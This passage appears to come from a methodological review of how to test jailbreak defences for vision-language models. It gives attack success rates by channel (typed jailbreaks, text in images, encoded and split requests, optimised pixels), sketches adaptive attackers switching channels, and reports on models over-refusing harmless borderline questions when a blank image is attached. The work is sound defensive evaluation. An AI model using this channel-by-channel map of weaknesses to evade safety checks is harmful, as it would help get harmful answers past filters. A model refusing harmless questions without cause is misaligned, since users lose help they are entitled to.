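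Differing definitions of harm may explain some of the misses. *OmniSafeBench-MM* covers 50 kinds of risk, from cybersecurity to stereotypes, and counts an answer as harmful if it scores at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness. A guard with a narrower definition would let many of those answers through, and a developer who shares that definition might not consider them failures.

Output checks can also be combined with defences applied earlier in the process. On GPT-4o, AdaShield-S let 37.93% of the MML attacks succeed, and Llama Guard 3 missed about 35% of MML's successes. If the two failed independently, about 13% of attacks would get through both. Their failures probably aren't independent, since a request that succeeds despite a warning may also produce an answer that is hard to recognise as harmful. *OmniSafeBench-MM* tested the defences separately, so the benefit of combining them is unknown.

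The best evidence on typed jailbreaks comes from text-only research. Azulay and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which very accurately detected unsafe answers from language models. Such classifiers should also work on a vision-language model's answers to typed jailbreaks, but the multimodal benchmarks don't include this test.

### Coverage by attack type

The table gives attack success rates before and after each defence. The figures for AdaShield, JailGuard and VLGuard on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are averages from *MMJ-Bench*. All the figures for optimised pixels are also averages from *MMJ-Bench*, and use the ImgJP attack. The remaining rates are from *OmniSafeBench-MM*, measured on LLaVA-1.5 for VLGuard and CoCa and on GPT-4o for the rest. "Untested" means that none of the tests described above covered that combination of attack and defence, although the paper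 that introduced the defence may have.

| Defence | Text jailbreak | Words in image (FigStep) | Picture and phrase (MM-SafetyBench) | Encoded request (MML) | Split request (HIMRD) | Optimised pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition and classifier | Untested | 30–40% judged harmful | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Llama Guard 4 on input | Untested | 10% → 9% | Untested | 57% → 56% | 13% → 1% | Untested |
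| QGuard on input | Untested | 10% → 3% | Untested | 57% → 0.1% | 13% → 1% | Untested |
| ECSO | Untested | 10% → 8% | 37.6% safer on LLaVA-1.5 | 57% → 27% | 13% → 6% | Untested |
| AdaShield | Untested | 25% → 1% | 22% → 2% | 57% → 38% | 13% → 1% | Untested |
| Added noise | Untested | Little effect | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| CIDER | Untested | 10% → 9% | Untested | 57% → 55% | 13% → 10% | 42% → 3% |
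| JailGuard | Untested | 25% → 12% | 22% → 12% | 57% → 56% | 13% → 10% | 42% → 21% |
| VLGuard | Untested | 31% → 9% | 25% → 8% | 0.7% → 1.1% | 20% → 1% | 37% → 2% |
| Textual unlearning | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| HiddenDetect | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| CoCa | Untested | 15% → 0% | Untested | 0.7% → 0.1% | 20% → 0.3% | Untested |
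| Llama Guard 3 on output | Untested | 10% → 9% | Untested | 57% → 20% | 13% → 8% | Untested |
| MLLM-Protector | Untested | 10% → 5% | Untested | 57% → 0.3% | 13% → 4% | Untested |
| Qwen3Guard on output | Untested | Untested | Untested | Visual cipher only: most harmful answers flagged | Untested | Untested |

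## Testing a defence separately for text and images

The two benchmarks that compare defences leave out text jailbreaks. A developer could add them to the image-borne attacks and compute one attack success rate for the whole collection, but this pooled score could make a useful defence look almost worthless.

### What a pooled score hides

JailBreakV-28K, which combines text jailbreaks already known to work with image-borne attacks, has the numbers to show this. Luo and colleagues report a pooled score of 50.1% for LLaVA-1.5 13B. Over 28,000 cases, that is about 14,028 successful attacks. The 20,000 text cases form four equal groups, one for each kind of attached image, with success rates of 64.9%, 66.4%, 64.8% and 66.1%. The average is 65.55%, so the number of successful text attacks was about

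$$20{,}000 \times 0.6555 = 13{,}110.$$

The remaining 918 successes must have come from the 8,000 image-borne cases, which gives a success rate of

$$\frac{918}{8{,}000} \approx 11.5\%.$$

Suppose one defence stops every image-borne attack and does nothing about text, while another stops every text attack and does nothing about images. Their pooled scores would be

$$\frac{13{,}110}{28{,}000} \approx 46.8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{918}{28{,}000} \approx 3.3\%.$$

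Each defence stops every attack in one channel and has no effect in the other, but the pooled score makes the image defence look like a failure. Its pooled score of 46.8% happens to match the published score for LLaVA-1.5 7B with no defence, so pooled scores alone can't distinguish a 13B model immune to image-borne attacks from an unprotected 7B model.

A mediocre text defence could match the perfect image defence by stopping only 918 of the successful text attacks, which would lower the text success rate from 65.6% to 61.0%.

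The pooled score also depends on how many cases of each kind the benchmark happens to contain. If a share $w$ of the cases are text attacks, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{ASR}_{\text{text}} + (1-w)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{image}}.$$

In JailBreakV-28K, $w$ is about 0.71. The same model would score 38.5% with equal numbers of text and image-borne cases, and 26.9% with 8,000 text cases and 20,000 image-borne ones. The benchmark's actual ratio comes from pairing each text prompt with four images and doesn't reflect how often attackers use each channel.

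A pooled score would be more meaningful if it weighted text and image attacks in the proportions a product receives them, because it would then estimate the share of those attacks that succeed. But once a defence closed one channel, attackers would presumably move to the other, and the weights would soon be out of date.

### When two scores are not enough

Separate scores for text and images also have problems, because some attacks split a request between the two. A typed question might ask how to make the product shown without the neighbours noticing, while the image shows a jar of plum jam. If a developer counted this as an image-borne attack, a filter that caught the suspicious typed words would seem good at checking images. Llama Guard 4's good result against HIMRD's split requests could be misread this way. The simplest solution is to give split requests their own score.

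Separate tests are useful even for output filters, which check the answer rather than the request. The output filters tested on GPT-4o caught very different shares of the answers obtained by different attacks. If a filter works equally well for both channels, separate tests will show that, and the developer can then justifiably combine the results. A developer who has only the pooled score can't recover the separate ones.

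An attacker needs only one route that works. If a model resists 99% of typed requests but only 60% of those presented as images, the average of about 80% overstates its safety against an attacker who can choose between them. A developer therefore has to measure each route separately to find the weakest.

If the test sends the same requests through both channels, the developer can also count how many requests succeed through at least one of them. Call that share $U$. With success rates $p_T$ for text and $p_I$ for images,

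$$\max(p_T, p_I) \le U \le \min(1,\; p_T + p_I).$$

If 30% of harmful requests succeed as text and 25% of the same requests succeed as images, an attacker who can try both will succeed on between 30% and 55% of them. The more the two sets of successful requests overlap, the lower the figure. The developer can't calculate it from the two success rates alone and needs the result for each request in both formats.

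### The effect of a blank image

A typed request usually comes without an image, so comparing it with an image-borne one changes both how the request is delivered and whether an image is present. In their September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues attached a blank image to typed requests and showed how much the presence of an image alone matters.

The harmless requests included neutral instructions and borderline questions, which sound harmful but aren't. The borderline questions and the harmful requests both came from the OR-Bench benchmark. Each cell below covers 100 requests and gives the rate without an image, then with the blank image.

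| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Attack success on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

On three of the four models, the blank image raised refusals of borderline questions by 23 to 51 percentage points, far more than it lowered the attack success rate. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly changed. On the other three, the extra caution mostly affected people asking harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

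The borderline questions in the table covered only two of OR-Bench's ten topics, deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on three of the models with 30 questions from each of the ten. They concluded that the first test had understated how much the defence increases refusals of harmless questions.

The effect of adding a blank image varies by model. It raised the success rate of harmful requests from 48% to 81% on Pixtral 12B and by 39 points on LLaVA-1.5 7B. Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B showed no clear change. Qwen3-VL-8B became about 30 points more likely to refuse borderline questions in each of three runs. The researchers ran that model themselves with no filter around it, so the added caution can't come only from the moderation systems of commercial services.

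The image's colour and size also affected how often the models refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on borderline questions was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate was 16 points higher with a large white image than with a small one. The longer input did not cause this increase, since adding the same number of tokens as harmless filler text did not make the model refuse more often.

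Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more borderline questions when its system message mentioned an attached file, though no condition included an image. It refused 14% with no system message, 24% when a system message told it to respond to the text of the request, and 40% when that message also mentioned any attached file. This could affect image-borne attacks, whose typed instructions often refer to an image.

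### Why text needs two conditions

A test should therefore send each text jailbreak both alone and with a blank image. The two conditions make it possible to divide the difference between an image-borne attack and its typed version into two parts:

$$p_{\text{image}} - p_{\text{text}} = (p_{\text{image}} - p_{\text{blank}}) + (p_{\text{blank}} - p_{\text{text}}).$$

The last bracket is the effect of attaching an image, and the one before it is the effect of moving the request into that image. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, attaching a blank image cut the success rate of harmful typed requests from 18% to zero. If the same requests also scored zero when written in an image, moving the words there would have made no further difference, but researchers who hadn't tested a blank image might conclude that the model was especially good at refusing requests written in images.

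A study of Pixtral 12B could err in the opposite direction. Requests in images succeed 81% of the time, 33 points more than typed requests alone, which would look like a weakness to image-borne attacks. But the same typed requests also succeed 81% of the time when a blank image is attached.

Developers still need a text-only test alongside the blank-image one, since many attackers will not attach an image. The effect of a blank image may also differ between jailbreaks, so a developer can't measure it once and apply the result to all of them. Zhang and colleagues put 100 harmful requests into four encoded forms and sent them to Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding a blank image lowered the success rate for three of the forms, by as much as 12 points, and raised it by 10 points for the fourth, although that increase could be due to chance.

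Researchers have tested many defences on LLaVA-1.5, which becomes much easier to attack when any image is present. A defence that reduces the success of image-borne attacks on this model may be detecting harmful images or just cancelling the effect of having an image at all. Testing the defence on harmful typed requests paired with a blank image would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### A fairer test

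*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* uses a design close to what a developer would need. It combines eight image conditions (no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and writing in three styles) with three kinds of typed text, for about 11,300 cases per model. But the benchmark uses plain requests instead of text jailbreaks, and it counts refusals instead of harmful answers.

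A developer could test a defence by sending each request in at least five ways: as a text jailbreak alone, as the same jailbreak with a blank image, as the same jailbreak written in an image, as a picture with a neutral question, and split between text and image. The blank image should be the same size as the one containing the written jailbreak. If the defence is supposed to handle ciphers or QR codes, the test needs to include those too, with a typed counterpart where one exists.

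Each case should run with and without the defence. Let $y_{id}$ equal 1 if request $i$ gets a harmful answer through delivery $d$, and 0 otherwise. The defence's effect on that delivery is

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_{id}^{\text{without}} - y_{id}^{\text{with}}\right).$$

Because each request is tested in both channels, a difficult set of requests can't make the defence look better or worse in one of them. All cases should run at about the same time, since commercial models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero. Each case should also get the same number of attempts.

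The same judge needs to score all the answers, but that doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the choice of judge can affect some attacks more than others. When Weng and colleagues switched from GPT-4 to the HarmBench classifier, the average success rates of the three attacks that put harmful content in the image fell by 43% to 51%. The rates for the attacks that used optimised pixels and a plainly typed request fell by only 7% to 12%. FigStep had a higher success rate than the pixel attack ImgJP when GPT-4 was the judge, but a lower one with the classifier.

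People should label a sample of answers from each delivery method, so the developer can see whether the judge makes different mistakes for text and images. The judge should receive only the plain request and the answer, so that the image or jailbreak wording can't influence its decision.

Every forbidden request should have a harmless twin on a similar subject. If jam recipes are forbidden and chutney recipes are allowed, the twin of a request for plum jam is a request for plum chutney. Sending the twins through each channel in ordinary wording shows how often the defence interferes with harmless requests. Sending them in the same disguise as the attacks shows whether the model simply refuses anything disguised.

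Zhang and colleagues give a way to compare the costs and benefits. If a share $\pi$ of requests are harmful, a measure that causes extra refusals breaks even when preventing one harmful answer is worth

$$k^* = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta_{\text{harmless}}}{\Delta_{\text{harmful}}}$$

refusals of harmless requests. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the blank image added 51 points of unnecessary refusals and removed 18 points of harmful answers. If 1% of the requests were harmful, preventing one harmful answer would have to be worth about 280 unnecessary refusals. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, so it's better for comparing defences than for deciding whether to use one.

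A fixed set of attacks can't show how well a defence works once attackers learn about it. An attacker who knows that a filter extracts writing from images might use a picture with no writing in it, and one facing a filter on typed text might move the whole request into an image. The test should include at least one adaptive attack for each channel, with the same number of queries and the same information about the defence. Otherwise, one channel may look weaker only because the researchers attacked it harder.

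**Chance.** Only the requests whose outcome changed say anything about whether two conditions differ. The exact McNemar test, which Zhang and colleagues used, asks how often coin flips would split those requests at least as unevenly. The blank image stopped 18 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and caused no new successes, so

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{18} \approx 0.000008.$$

On GPT-4o mini, the defence stopped five jailbreaks and caused none, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold ($p \approx 0.06$).

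Finally, the developer should report the highest success rate beside the average. The highest of several measured rates tends to be above that attack's true rate, because an attack is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its result. If seven attacks each had a true success rate of 10%, and the developer tried each on 200 requests, the highest measured rate would be around 13% if the errors were independent. Repeating the most successful attack on new requests would give a fairer estimate.

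### An invented example

The results below are invented. Suppose a developer tests a defence on 200 requests for jam recipes, which are forbidden, and 200 requests for chutney recipes, which are allowed. The chutney requests come through the same channel, text or image, as the jam requests but contain no jailbreak wording. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then with it.

| Delivery (invented results) | Jam recipes obtained | Chutney recipes refused |
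|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreak, no image | 30% → 6% | 4% → 7% |
| Text jailbreak, blank image | 24% → 5% | 9% → 12% |
| Same jailbreak written in an image | 22% → 18% | 10% → 13% |
| Picture with a neutral question | 28% → 26% | 9% → 11% |
| Request split between text and image | 20% → 12% | 8% → 12% |
| Adaptive text attack, blank image | 35% → 16% | Not applicable |
| Adaptive image-borne attack | 37% → 36% | Not applicable |
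| Average | 28% → 17% | 8% → 11% |

The defence lowers the average attack success rate by 11 points, but nearly all of that drop comes from the text attacks. Average success falls from about 30% to 9% for the three text attacks, but only from 29% to about 27% for the three image-borne attacks. The highest success rate falls only from 37% to 36%, so an attacker who knows to use an image can still succeed almost as often as before.

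That one-point drop, from 74 successful requests to 72, might be due to chance. If the defence stopped six of the original successes but four requests that had previously failed now succeeded, the McNemar test would give a $p$ of about 0.75.

The jailbreak written in an image can be compared cleanly with the same jailbreak typed alongside a blank image, because both include an image. Without the defence, the image version succeeds 22% of the time and the typed version 24%. The defence lowers the typed version's success rate by 19 percentage points and the image version's by 4, a gap of 15 points. Using the typed jailbreak without an image as the comparison would give a gap of 20 points, but part of that gap would come from attaching an image.

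The defence is also a worse bargain for people who send pictures. For text without an image, it prevents 24 points of harmful answers and adds 3 points of unnecessary refusals. For pictures, it prevents 2 points and adds 2. If 1% of requests through each channel were for jam, the break-even values would be

$$99 \times \frac{3}{24} \approx 12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 99 \times \frac{2}{2} = 99.$$

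The defence is justified only if preventing one harmful answer is worth refusing about 12 chutney recipes for typed requests, or 99 for pictures. The developer might reasonably keep the defence for typed requests and look for a different one for images.

### What developers and benchmarks report

In its 2025 GPT-5 system card addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported results for jailbreaks separately from results for forbidden requests that combined text and images. For the jailbreak test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. The updated model avoided unsafe answers 95.7% to 98.1% of the time, depending on the subject.

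OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did about as well as its predecessor on the jailbreak test but worse on self-harm requests with images. A pooled score might have hidden this problem, which affected one topic and one type of input.

The same layout appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The image tests again use forbidden requests that combine text and images, and OpenAI found that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak tests are more demanding. Half of the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and other attackers could adjust their approach over several turns. For those, OpenAI gives the chance that the model withstands every one of $n$ attempts, which is the opposite of a best-of-k success rate:

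$$\text{defender success}(n) = 1 - \text{ASR}_{\text{best-of-}n}.$$

This measures the worst outcome over repeated attempts, but not across different channels. OpenAI's description of the jailbreak tests doesn't mention images, and its description of the image tests doesn't mention jailbreaks or typed versions of the same requests, so the results can't show whether Astra is better at refusing requests made in text or in images. The jailbreak tests also leave out the classifiers that protect the released product, so they can't show which channel those classifiers cover.

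The public benchmark JailBreakV-28K reports a score for each kind of attack as well as a pooled score, but it attaches an image to every text jailbreak it sends to a vision-language model. *MMJailBench* and *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* both include requests with no image and with a blank one, which helps separate the effect of an image's presence from that of its content. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks fail to test the two separately, which is often true.

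In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) give five models separate safety scores for text-only and vision-language attacks. Higher scores are safer. The last column, which is not in the paper, averages the two scores with equal weight to show the effect of pooling them.

| Model | Text-only attacks | Vision-language attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
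| GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 97.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.2% | 75.4% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 46.4% | 68.3% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.4% | 78.9% | 56.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 31.4% | 58.7% | 45.1% |

Grok and Qwen3-VL are almost tied on average, but Grok is 13 points ahead on text and Qwen3-VL is more than 10 points ahead in the vision-language setting. (Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or near last in every text-only evaluation, but it ranks second under attack in their own figures.) A company choosing between the two for a text-only chatbot could reasonably choose differently from one that needed to process customers' photographs.

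All five models scored higher in the vision-language setting, but this doesn't show that they handle images more safely than text. The text-only attacks included multi-turn conversations, ciphers and requests disguised as code, and there is no sign that the researchers delivered the same attacks through images. The vision-language attacks may have been easier to resist.
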